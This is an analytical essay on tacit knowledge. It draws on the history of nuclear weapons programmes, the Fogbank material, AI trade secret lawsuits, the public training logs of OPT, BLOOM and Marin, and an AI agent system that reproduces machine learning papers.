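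The visits also created trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow team believed the Russian results, although they had not seen a single high reading. Believing a result is different from having the skill to reproduce it, but the belief kept them going through months of failure, when they might otherwise have stopped too soon. Contact may not have been essential, however. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian measurements, using tungsten wire.

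### Two attempts to copy the first atomic bomb

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that humanity could, in a sense, uninvent the bomb. The physics in textbooks would survive disarmament, but designers' skills would be lost if nobody practised them for perhaps two generations. A state that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it.

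MacKenzie and Spinardi used "tacit" in more than one sense. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, described tacit knowledge as "the kind of knowledge that cannot be written down". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a looser definition of theirs, which covers knowledge that nobody has stated and "perhaps" nobody can. Their historical evidence mostly fits the looser definition.

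They began with Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years of its planning, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical engineering that the physicists had underestimated. This shows that knowing the physics was not enough. But the rest of the know-how did not yet exist in documents or in people and had to be invented, so the episode isn't evidence of how well know-how transfers.

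The Soviet programme is closer to a test, because it had documents from the American project but nobody who had worked on it. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet designers decided to copy it, which took four years, slightly longer than the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, Fuchs's material did little to reduce the experimental work, and the team had to repeat all the calculations. The documents did make the team confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once.

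Britain had people without most of the documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but under the agreement with the Americans they left the written records behind, and in 1946 a new American law ended the collaboration. So they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs, by then working for the British, was especially helpful because he remembered so much and had secretly taken papers with him. The British set out to copy the American bomb, but they took five years, changed the design, and ran into practical problems throughout. An early plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic energy research, including reactors, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 outside its industrial workforce, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

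Not all of the British difficulties came from tacit knowledge. The scientists had to redo some experiments because the numerical results were recorded in files at Los Alamos that they could no longer access. Other gaps existed because no one in the British group had worked on those parts of the project. A group of experts knows only what its members happened to do and can remember, which is a reason to value complete records.

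MacKenzie's account also includes programmes that had neither a full description nor experienced designers, and the dates are awkward for any simple theory.

| Programme | Design documents from an earlier programme | Designers from an earlier programme | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | None | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from Fuchs | None | 1945–1949 |
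| Britain | Manual written from memory, some papers | Yes | 1947–1952 |
| France | None known | None | 1955–1960 |
| China | Scraps left by Soviet advisers | None | About 1955–1964 |

Britain had experienced designers and took as long as France, which had none, so the length of a programme is a poor measure of how much know-how it lacked. The British designers may still have helped, since France started later and could draw on more published science.

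The obvious alternative explanation is materials and industry. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry in a country wrecked by war, however good Fuchs's documents were. Britain had less money to produce the necessary materials, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi report all of this themselves. Khariton's remark about repeating the experiments is better evidence than the dates because it concerns the amount of design work, but he had an obvious reason to stress how much his team had done.

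They also acknowledge that the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded at their first test. If the essential skill passed only from person to person, several should have failed. The conspicuous failures came from an American laboratory, Livermore, founded in 1952. It had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests were embarrassments. The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), uses Livermore to argue that documents achieve little on their own. But Livermore had chosen not to copy the Los Alamos designs, so its failures also show that new designs are risky.

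Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure, but doesn't stop it. He also points out that what counts as tacit changes. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

The designers' judgement is the part of this history most like the research judgement at issue in AI labs. By the 1990s the American laboratories had put much of their understanding into simulation programs, some up to a million lines long. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs did not replace human judgement. According to Dennis, it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer, and the country never had more than about 50 people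 at that level. Experts can be expected to say that their expertise is irreplaceable, but missing documents do not easily explain why someone who already knows the physics and can read the files would need ten years of training.

### A material whose makers did not know how they made it

In these cases the know-how had to move from one organisation to another, but with Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, an organisation had trouble repeating its own work. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant. It later needed more to refurbish an ageing warhead. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an account in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal, which dated the decision to restart production to 2000. By then, almost all of the institutional knowledge had gone.

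GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost of the resulting problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. The auditors also found that the responsible agency had kept few records and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. In a reply that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation posted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having lost the recipe. It blamed the ordinary difficulty of restarting a complex process, and conceded that retirements had made this harder.

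The delay also had managerial causes. According to GAO, the agency set an unrealistic schedule for the new plant, opened it about a year late and didn't carry out its plan to test the process in an existing pilot plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit was evidence of terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise. So the $69 million can't all be attributed to the missing know-how.

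The Los Alamos journal also gave a technical explanation. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern suppliers' more thorough cleaning removed it, and the new batches came out wrong. The old records didn't mention the impurity because the people who wrote them didn't know it mattered, so bringing them all out of retirement might not have helped. Investigators discovered the impurity's role by comparing the old process with the new, and after that anyone could write it down.

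The impurity's role was strictly tacit only by default, like the purpose of the inherited data-processing step. Such gaps matter less in software because a lab can copy it exactly. By contrast, a British group built what looked like an exact copy of a TEA laser, but could not get it to work and never found out why. Exact copying protects a lab only while everything else stays the same, though. New chips or a new source of training data could remove something essential, much as the cleaner ingredient did.

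### What an employee may take to a rival

AI labs have not provided such a clean case. People and files often leave together, and outsiders learn about it mainly through the courts. Attorneys told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*) that companies are turning to trade secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and AI technology has little other legal protection.

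Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. It need not be written down. An engineer who memorises a rival's settings and uses them in a new job may break the law, just like one who copies the file. But American courts treat the general skill, knowledge and experience that people gain at work as belonging to them. An engineer who has watched fifty training runs go wrong may take her improved ability to spot problems to a competitor, but not her old employer's list of alert thresholds.

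Courts enforce this distinction by making the owner identify the secret. In California, a company suing under state law must identify it with "reasonable particularity" before demanding the other side's documents about it. Federal law has no identical rule about timing, but a company still can't win without specifying its secret.

A company can meet this requirement only if it has written the know-how down or could do so. Strictly tacit know-how will rarely qualify, because nobody can describe it to a judge. Trade secret cases are therefore a biased sample. They can show that a company had valuable know-how that was in its records or that its staff could state, but not how much tacit skill the departing employee also took.

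A Texas dispute over self-driving trucks shows how quickly recorded know-how can lose its value. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes how CreateAI sued Bot Auto, a company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. One of the alleged secrets was a detailed system for labelling road images, which CreateAI had developed at great expense to train several neural networks. Bot Auto used a single transformer, a newer type of network that needed far less labelling by hand. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the refusal to grant a temporary injunction, partly because the evidence suggested that the old labelling rules were of little use to the new system. The ruling was preliminary, and some of the testimony came from a former CreateAI chief executive who now worked for Bot Auto. It doesn't establish that his skill was what transferred. But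 if the ruling is right about the technology, even a perfect copy of the labelling files would have helped Bot Auto very little.

The best-known dispute between frontier labs is also hard to interpret. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets about its Grok models and data centres. xAI accused engineers of copying source code, which is a claim about files, and a departing finance executive of taking knowledge of how xAI built data centres so quickly, which is largely a claim about what the executive remembered. OpenAI denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal secrets, or that the former employees used any at OpenAI. She decided only whether the allegations,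 if true, would amount to a case, not whether the copying had happened, and no court had by then found that OpenAI benefited from it.

Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of uploading more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023, while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. The files concerned the chips, networks and software that Google uses to run large AI workloads. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found that the files contained trade secrets and convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

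The verdict confirms that a frontier company had a great deal of valuable know-how in documents that one employee could copy. It doesn't show that a rival could have built Google's system from them, because theft is a crime whether or not the thief can use what he takes. Ding was also offering experience as well as files. According to prosecutors, a document for his start-up claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The experience of the Soviet bomb designers suggests that replication is harder than "just" implies, although software is easier to replicate than a bomb.

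### What high pay is evidence of

Signing bonuses like those Meta reportedly offered show that employers expect experienced researchers to be worth a lot. But a lab could be paying for a researcher's memory of a rival's secrets, for her judgement, or for time.

If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, a researcher who makes that spending 1% more productive is worth $100 million a year. She could do this by remembering a number or by having unusually good taste in experiments, so we can't tell from a large bonus which of the two the lab is paying for.

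The pattern of offers would be more informative than their size. Memory of secrets goes out of date, so a lab that mainly wanted secrets would pay most for people who had just left a rival's current project, and much less for the same people two years later. It would also risk a lawsuit. Judgement should keep its value for longer, and a lab that wanted it should pay nearly as much for people who have it but have never worked on anything secret. A lab in a hurry might pay for anyone who has done the job before, even if its own staff could work everything out within six months, which is as much time as the British laser builders could have saved with one conversation about banister rail.

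In the 1930s the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington. The inventor's group at Berkeley had published many papers about the machine, but Tuve still hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that it worked. Dennis takes this as a sign that the knowledge was embodied in people, though Tuve might have managed without the graduate, more slowly and with more mistakes.

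A company that hires a rival's researcher can't read the rival's files, so it would be more useful to know what happens at the lab that loses her but keeps its records. If her project continues as before, her colleagues either had the same know-how or found it in the files. If it stalls for months, the files may have been missing something, or her colleagues may not have had time to read them, whereas an AI agent would.

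## What the records of a large training run contain and omit

When a researcher leaves a lab, her code, experiment trackers and messages stay behind. How much a successor or an AI agent can learn from them depends on what people write down during a run. Frontier labs don't let outsiders read these records, but a few other projects have published theirs, including embarrassing details.

### Projects that opened their files

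In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, designed to roughly match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) covers the troubles of the training run in a few paragraphs and refers readers to a logbook for exact details. The logbook is 114 pages long, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes from it. Many entries are as terse as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", meaning that one machine had failed and the run had to restart.

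The same year, an open research collaboration called BigScience trained BLOOM, a model of about the same size. BigScience (2022) used 416 chips of a public supercomputer and put the run's measurements online during training. Its engineers also kept diaries, which they called chronicles, but kept detailed ones only for "some of the main trainings". Hugging Face's blog post *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* aimed to explain the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models. The team was able to explain a good deal of it there, so some of this knowledge was hidden only because nobody had published it.

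The fullest recent records come from Marin, a project that trains language models in public and aims to record every step from raw data to finished model, including failed experiments. Each experiment typically has a discussion page, a report in the experiment tracker and, in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a conclusion of a sentence or two. The Allen Institute for AI saves and releases copies of its OLMo models from many points in training.

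People who have trained large models say that finished papers are a poor guide to the work. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that research reports show only what worked and leave out the late-night debugging and the bug that damaged a run unnoticed. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the paper. The working records of a run contain much of what the publications omit.

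### What each kind of record captures

A newcomer trying to understand one of a team's choices would want to know the setting the team chose, the result, the reason for the choice and the alternatives it rejected. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the open projects, of where to look for each.

| Record | Setting | Result | Reason | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and its history | Yes | No | Sometimes, in comments and reviews | Often, as deleted code |
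| Configuration files | Yes | No | Rarely | Only in older versions |
| Experiment tracker | Yes | Yes | Only if someone adds a note | Yes, if the team tried it |
| Run logs | Partly | Yes, including crashes | No | No |
| Design documents | As planned | No | Yes | Often |
| Chat messages | In fragments | First impressions | Often | Often |
| Incident reports | What changed | Yes | Yes, with hindsight | What the team tried |
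| Agent transcripts | Yes | Yes | As the agent states it | Often |

Code is the most exact of these records, but a lab's current code may differ from the code that produced its current model. Late in the training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, the team found that it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training data contained the test questions. This should have raised the score, but the leaked copies used a different format, and the model had learned that format so thoroughly that it did badly on the standard one. Marin had already changed its code to drop the file of test questions, but the run used a copy of the data saved on the cluster before the change. An agent reading only the current code would have ruled out a leak. To find it, the agent would have had to check the saved data, or at least compare its date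 with the date of the fix.

The code used for BLOOM's run, by contrast, was ahead of the project's official code. In May 2022 the run kept freezing during checks on held-out text. stas00 (2022), an engineer on the project, described the fix in *deadlock workaround*. The team stopped using separate helper processes to load the held-out text but kept two for the training data, because removing those would have slowed training. A few lines on a code-review page recorded the setting, the reason and the rejected alternative. But stas00 had edited the live copy of the code directly, and the fix reached the official version 13 days later. Someone who relied on the official history would get the date of the fix wrong and might misread anything that happened in between.

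Configuration files show what changed during a run better than they show why. At step 18,500, the Marin team cut the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step, from 8,192 to 7,680. At step 21,010, the team restored it to 8,192. The team had made the cut because it lost one of its four groups of chips, and 8,192 doesn't divide evenly by three. Even without an explanation, a reader could work this out by noticing that the hardware changed at the same steps.

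The experiment tracker stores settings next to results, which makes this kind of inference much easier. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* recommends logging the code and data versions, the loss over time, the load on the chips and the saved copies of the model, among other things. It adds that the OPT team kept the logbook even though it had its curves in a tracker, because "curves alone do not explain intent".

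Someone who knows what to look for can still learn a lot from a run's curves and code before anyone has written an explanation down. Near step 190,000 of Marin's run, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text didn't move. Damage to the model should have changed both, so the data must have changed, although nobody had touched the mixture. The team blamed its shuffling code. To save memory, the code calculated the position of each piece of data with the formula p(x) = (ax + b) mod N, where N is the number of pieces and a and b are fixed. The formula moves through the data in equal jumps of size a, so if a is very small and the data isn't already mixed, long stretches of training use similar documents. The team restarted the phase with a better shuffle, and the problem disappeared. It also changed the maths data in that restart, so this wasn't a clean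 test, but the explanation fits.

Run logs also record crashes and restarts. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures, and estimated more than 70 automatic ones from the number of machines they had replaced. Even a long log can leave open simple questions, such as how long the training lasted. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, the start and end dates are 63 calendar days apart, but Susan Zhang, who helped lead the project, said the training took 56 days. The explanation may well be in the 114-page log.

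Saved copies of a model also help researchers form hypotheses about a training run afterward. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* used them to measure how the numbers inside one OLMo model had grown or shrunk during training, and identified two changes that might have made the run unstable. Testing either hypothesis would take new runs.

Teams most often give reasons in design documents and experiment pages, but a summary can mislead a reader who stops there. In its list of experiments, Marin concludes that a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve towards a planned end, "is best". Yet the project trained its 8-billion-parameter model with a schedule that holds the rate steady and lowers it for short periods. In its retrospective on that model, the team explains that it wanted to keep training for as long as it had chips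 and data, without fixing the end in advance, and that earlier work had found this more flexible schedule did just as well.

Outsiders can't easily judge what a team's chat contains. The page about BLOOM's freezing problem links to a public summary and, for the full discussion, to the team's private Slack. An agent working inside the project could have read that discussion. So some of what the open projects seem to have left unwritten was written down but not published.

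Agent transcripts are the newest type of record, and teams can decide in advance what they should contain. Marin instructs its AI agents to keep a research logbook, which must start with the project's motivation, the agent's first hypotheses and what evidence would be enough to stop. Each experiment gets an identifier, such as MOE-HC-001, that the agent repeats in the logbook, the tracker and the discussion page. *AI Researcher Hub* describes software that automatically records an agent's commands, file changes and results, and stores decisions in the form "chose A over B, because…". Few human researchers have kept such complete notes. An agent's stated reason may not be the real reason for its choice, as is also true of people, but readers can partly check it against the commands and results recorded around it.

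### An unstable run, step by step

In 2025 the Marin team was training its 32-billion-parameter model with almost the same recipe that had worked at 8 billion. It wrote two accounts of what went wrong, first an informal report in June and then a more orderly retrospective.

The trouble showed up as loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's prediction errors. The team had seen far fewer in the smaller model and in trial runs with a larger one. Each time, the loss came back down quickly. Some people outside the project said the run was doomed, while others, whom Marin's June report calls "trusted people", said privately that it was probably fine. The team carried on and added more measurements.

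At every step, the training software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. These measurements showed that the size of the gradient was usually about 0.2, and that a much larger one often came before a spike. The software already shrank any gradient larger than 1.0. At about step 56,400, the team lowered this limit to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

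The team then looked at the updates, the changes the software makes to the parameters after adjusting the gradient. Unusually large updates appeared even earlier than the large gradients. From about step 72,200, the software shrank any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. The team also began skipping the worst updates entirely, on a tip from Luca Soldaini, an outside researcher. According to the retrospective, limiting the updates may have made the spikes milder. The team also accidentally switched this limit off for a few thousand steps, which may have contributed to what happened next.

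The loss spiked around step 80,000, then settled at a slightly higher level than before. The increase was tiny in absolute terms, but everyone had told the team that this pattern was a bad sign. The June report gives "I dunno why" as the explanation for the increase.

Several attempts to save the run failed. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, keeps a memory of recent updates. The team rebuilt this memory from the last good copy, which helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team also tried a newer optimizer called Muon, which looked promising until the loss began to climb. According to the retrospective, Muon probably needed more tuning.

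Finally, the team changed the model itself. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter to each token. They compare a list of numbers for the token, called the query, with lists for the earlier tokens, called the keys. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys before the comparison, which keeps the resulting scores from growing too large. The team added it to the copy of the model from step 80,000 and again raised the learning rate gradually from a low level. The loss rose at first but recovered within a few hundred steps, and the spikes stopped.

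Imagine a later reader who has the code, settings and curves but neither of the two reports.

| What the team did | What the reader could reconstruct | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Left the early spikes alone | The loss recovered each time | The private advice |
| Lowered the gradient limit to 0.2 | The change and the pattern behind it | Very little |
| Limited the updates | The change and its weak effect | That switching the limit off was an accident |
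| Treated the spike near step 80,000 as serious | The loss settled at a higher level | The rule that this is a bad sign |
| Gave up on Muon | The loss began to climb | Whether better settings would have saved it |
| Added QK-Norm | The spikes stopped | Why the team hadn't used it from the start |

Most of the missing items could have been written down. The rule about bad spikes fits in one sentence, and the team could have explained the accident to anyone who asked. The question about Muon is different because nobody knew the answer, and it would take more experiments to find out.

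Researchers at the Allen Institute and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes, and the Marin team knew about it. The team did not use it earlier because it had trained its 8-billion-parameter model without QK-Norm, and trials at 22 and 70 billion had gone smoothly. The team wrote in its June report that "we were too proud, too foolish to try." The decisive know-how was public, but the team misjudged whether it applied. A better archive would not have fixed that, although an agent with less pride might have raised the published warnings again at the first spike.

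The two reports also differ slightly. The June report says that the loss caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, and the retrospective says about 10 billion. They may have measured different points on the curve, which a reader with access to the tracker could quickly check. The retrospective is also more confident about the cause, which it says was in the attention mechanism. The success of QK-Norm is good evidence for this, but the retrospective notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it, so better settings might have been enough.

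### What is usually missing

Failed experiments often end without an explanation. Marin published the Muon run but did not find out why it failed. In the 8-billion-parameter run, a change of data caused a large rise in the loss on one set of web text. Marin offers a guess about formatting but says nobody has investigated it. Teams with a model to finish have good reason to move on before they understand a failure, because chips are expensive. The OPT logbook puts the cost of leaving the machines idle at $2,500 an hour.

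People also give many of their reasons aloud. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) includes notes from a talk Zhang gave about OPT. Five engineers had about three months with the chips and went through roughly ten false starts in the first month. They had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate. The notes are unofficial, but they help explain why a 114-page logbook can record so many changes and still leave a reader unsure why one argument persuaded the team. The OPT paper has similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues excluded some sources of training text because they caused instability in a small model, and others because the team had "otherwise deemed" them unsuitable. The paper doesn't explain that second judgment, though a member of the team presumably could have.

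Records rarely show how confident people were. When Marin mixed high-quality data into the last phase of its 8-billion-parameter run, it repeated some data sets more often than others, in ratios that it set "more or less arbitrarily". Without that admission, someone reading the configuration file couldn't tell those ratios from ones that took a hundred experiments to find. A colleague's approval can be just as misleading. When stas00 asked whether to adopt the fix for BLOOM's freezing problem, one colleague replied that he didn't have time to check it but to go ahead if necessary, and another said it looked alright.

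Marin has since found one way to record its expectations. According to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), the team predicted that a model with 129 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.252, announced the figure before the run started, and then achieved a lower loss. A public forecast shows what the team believed before it knew the result, which a retrospective can't do reliably. Forecasting works best for quantities that follow regular trends, and nobody will make a formal prediction about every small choice.

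Other notes were true, or seemed true, only for a particular model at a particular time. In experiments with its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin found that the training loss crept upwards once the learning rate fell low enough. Resetting the optimizer didn't help, nor did anything else the team tried. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* records the decision to treat 0.00003 as a floor for the learning rate. In the next run, the learning rate stopped at that floor, but the loss still rose.

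More detailed measurements then showed that the numbers in the model's output layer, which produces a score for every possible next token, were growing out of control. Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* reports the fix, z-loss, which adds a penalty of α(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores and α is a small constant, here 0.0001. The penalty grows as the largest scores grow, so training limits their growth. After adding z-loss, the team lowered the learning rate to 0.000017, well below the supposed floor.

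An agent that found only the earlier report would believe in a limit that doesn't exist. Even the later finding may not apply to other models. In the unstable run, z-loss stopped the output layer from growing, but in Marin's later experiments with models trained from scratch, it made that layer larger and shrank a different part of the model. An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the most recent report first and checking whether the model in it resembles the one it is training.

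Bugs can also invalidate old results. Some of OPT's early runs were worthless because of an error in the code that splits the model's calculations across chips, but their curves would look valid to anyone who didn't know when the team fixed the bug. About a fifth of the way through its 8-billion-parameter run, the Marin team discovered that it was still using an outdated Llama 2 setting for how the model tracks token order. That setting was in the files all along, unlike the impurity in Fogbank, so a careful reader could have noticed it before the team did.

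Some of the skill of reading these records may be strictly tacit. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a page in the ML Engineering handbook by an engineer who worked on BLOOM, says that people develop an intuition for loss curves after studying many of them. It warns that its explanations are more often "educated guesses" than real understanding. But the page presents loss curves with comments, so its author evidently thinks examples can teach some of this intuition.

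### How far open projects stand in for frontier labs

Few open records exist, and they come from models that were behind the frontier of their day. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists only six public logbooks from 2021 to 2023. OPT-175B, one of the largest models on the list, was built to match a model that OpenAI had described two years earlier. Frontier labs now run much larger experiments with more people, and no open record will include the problems that appear only at that size.

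Open projects are also unusual in having outside readers. The Marin team knew that strangers would read its reports, and some of them gave it advice during the run. Such readers give a team reason to explain its work, and perhaps also to make a messy process sound more sensible than it was. A frontier lab's staff write mainly for colleagues who already know the context, so their notes may be franker but harder to follow.

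Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who has led open training projects and talks off the record with leaders at frontier labs, advises companies to keep the core modelling team small as the company grows and, if possible, to put everyone in one room. This probably makes for better models, but people in one room can settle a question by talking, without writing down the answer. Lambert also warns against information silos, where one person or team knows something that others need, though in a footnote he calls them in many ways inevitable, "with the best employees holding so much know how". This is the most direct evidence here that important know-how stays in people's heads even at well-run labs. But Lambert doesn't distinguish between what these employees could explain and what they can't, and a silo could form either because they are too busy to write things down or because they are unable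 to.

Some practices Lambert describes would make even complete records harder to interpret. Leaders sometimes impose a technical decision that the experiments don't support, and the experiment tracker would then not contain the reason. Lambert also mentions "yolo runs", in which a team bets a large run on a bundle of changes without first testing each one carefully. If the run succeeds, the records show that the bundle worked but not which changes mattered. He calls managing such runs well "a coveted skill". His own team judged Tülu 3 by about ten main tests, but he says frontier labs use hundreds. When a change improves some scores and lowers others, somebody has to decide which to sacrifice, and a table of scores doesn't contain that decision.

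Teams inside a large lab may not be able to read each other's files. Lambert says labs often separate their reasoning teams from the rest of post-training, and that teams can work at a distance when they don't need to design things together. If file access is divided the same way, an agent with one team's permissions can read only part of the record. A lab worried about leaks or lawsuits may also delete chat messages early or tell staff not to put sensitive reasons in writing.

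On the other hand, frontier labs have strong reasons to keep better records than a small open project does. Their runs cost so much more that the cost of logging is trivial, and newcomers need some way to catch up. The OPT engineers spent large parts of the day watching curves, and anything they noticed but didn't log is lost. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the Marin team could train its 32-billion-parameter model while mostly working on other projects, because the software handled most interruptions. When software or an agent watches the run, the response to a failed machine is in code or a transcript that the next agent can read.

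## How well AI agents recover what research papers leave out

Another way to find out what a paper leaves out is to see whether someone who wasn't involved in the work can use the paper to reproduce the result. The British laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser ran this test unintentionally. Machine learning papers suit the test better because they usually report exact scores, and an AI agent can try to reproduce dozens of papers without asking anyone for help.

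When an agent rebuilds a paper's code and scores lower than the original, the score alone doesn't show what the agent was missing. Giving the agent extra resources helps to identify it. If code from related papers closes the gap, the missing know-how had been published elsewhere. If the agent closes the gap by running its own code and studying the results, a reader could work out the know-how by experiment. If the agent needs the authors' own code, they had recorded the know-how but left it out of the paper. If the agent fails even with the authors' code, data and trained model, the materials may have been incomplete, or the agent may have used them badly.

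### Related code and trial runs

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PaperRepro, a system of AI agents that turns a machine learning paper into working code. The paper describes the agents' resources as a ladder, on which each level includes everything below it.

| Level | What it adds | What the addition should settle | Their name for this know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
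| R0 | The paper itself | Whatever the paper states | None |
| R1 | The papers it cites, with their code | Which existing components the authors reused or adapted | Relational |
| R2 | Error messages, logs and scores from the agent's own attempts | Whether the code works as it should | Somatic |
| R3 | Code and run results from a wider group of similar papers | Conventions of the field, such as standard ways to prepare data | Collective |

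Their definition of tacit knowledge follows from the ladder. Let Φ be the set of decisions that someone must get right to rebuild the authors' code, and let R ⊢ φ mean that a particular agent with resources R can correctly determine the decision φ. The tacit knowledge in a paper is then

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R0 ⊬ φ and R3 ⊢ φ},

or every decision that the agent can't determine from the paper alone but can determine at the top of the ladder.

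K excludes any decision that depends on something the agent can't get from papers, code or trial runs. The definition therefore leaves out strictly tacit know-how, so PaperRepro's success can't show how much such know-how exists. The definition also depends on the agent, as it should, since a stronger model can infer more from the same paper.

The three names come from Collins's typology, but "somatic" no longer refers to the body. Li and colleagues' examples of it are array dimensions, the handling of numbers that grow too large or too small, and the training schedule. An agent can discover these by debugging, and they are written in the authors' own code. The ladder does not include that code, but someone who could open it would find most of what Li and colleagues call tacit, of all three kinds.

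PaperRepro has a separate mechanism for each kind. It starts with the target paper's references that have public code. Five language-model reviewers rank these by how useful their code would be. Each reference's score is its average rank plus half the standard deviation, so disagreement counts against it, and the system keeps the few with the lowest scores. For each of these, an agent sorts the components it needs, such as a loss function, into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch. In recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the code in the first draft came from cited papers.

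The second mechanism is trial and error. The agent runs the draft, reads the errors and logs, compares its scores with the published ones, edits the code and tries again.

The third mechanism deals with what Li and colleagues consider the hardest kind of tacit knowledge to acquire. PaperRepro practises beforehand on 191 other papers, grouped by how similar their implementations are. A language model looks for patterns that recur across a group and writes down those that also improve reproduction on a separate set of papers. In one group, the first round of practice produced basic engineering rules, the second training tricks, and the third advice about model design. Li and colleagues then passed this knowledge to four other models by giving them the notes, and all four improved, even when a smaller model had written the notes.

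The researchers tested the system on 40 papers about recommendation, time series and graph learning, which is machine learning on networks of connected items. Every system in the comparison used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. For each result, they calculated the gap between the official code's score and the agent's, as a percentage of the higher score. If the official code scores 80 and the agent's scores 72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100%.

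PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%. The next best system, AutoReproduce, averaged 34.72%, so the 24.68% improvement that Li and colleagues report is a difference in percentage points. PaperRepro did best on long-term forecasting (a 3.27% gap) and worst on detecting anomalies in time series (25.44%).

ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, was the weakest system, with an average gap of about 80%, compared with 10% for PaperRepro. It used the same model as PaperRepro and could run code and search the web, so it could have found much of the same public code. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how PaperRepro chose, organised and tested public material, although PaperRepro had also practised on 191 papers, which ReAct had not.

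Li and colleagues also removed one part of PaperRepro at a time. These are the average gaps:

| Part removed | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Component-by-component comparison with cited code | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Notes from the practice papers | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Selection of the most relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Feedback from trial runs | 49.55% | 52.33% |

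Trial runs mattered most, but they also let an agent fix crashes, and a crash counts as a gap of 100%. Their effect therefore doesn't show that most of the missing know-how was subtle. In recommendation, the four increases add up to about 109 percentage points, so the parts must overlap or depend on one another, and the figures can't be shares of the missing know-how.

In the experiments, extra material sometimes made results worse, which contradicts the formal definition's assumption that whatever an agent can determine with some resources, it can also determine with more. PaperRepro did best when it kept only two cited papers on two of the harder tasks and four on two easier ones, and keeping more made its results worse. It also selected papers better from summaries of their methods and experiments than from summaries of their full text. Removing the selection step quadrupled the gap, though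 this is a less direct test because the system also uses the selection scores to group its practice papers. The problem would be worse for an agent inside a lab, because a lab's archive is far larger than a list of citations.

The low average gap has some limits as evidence. The test papers date from 2025 or later, but the model may still have seen some of their code in training. The papers also come from fields where researchers routinely publish code and build on each other's. Someone trying to reproduce a frontier model would find far fewer closely related projects with public code.

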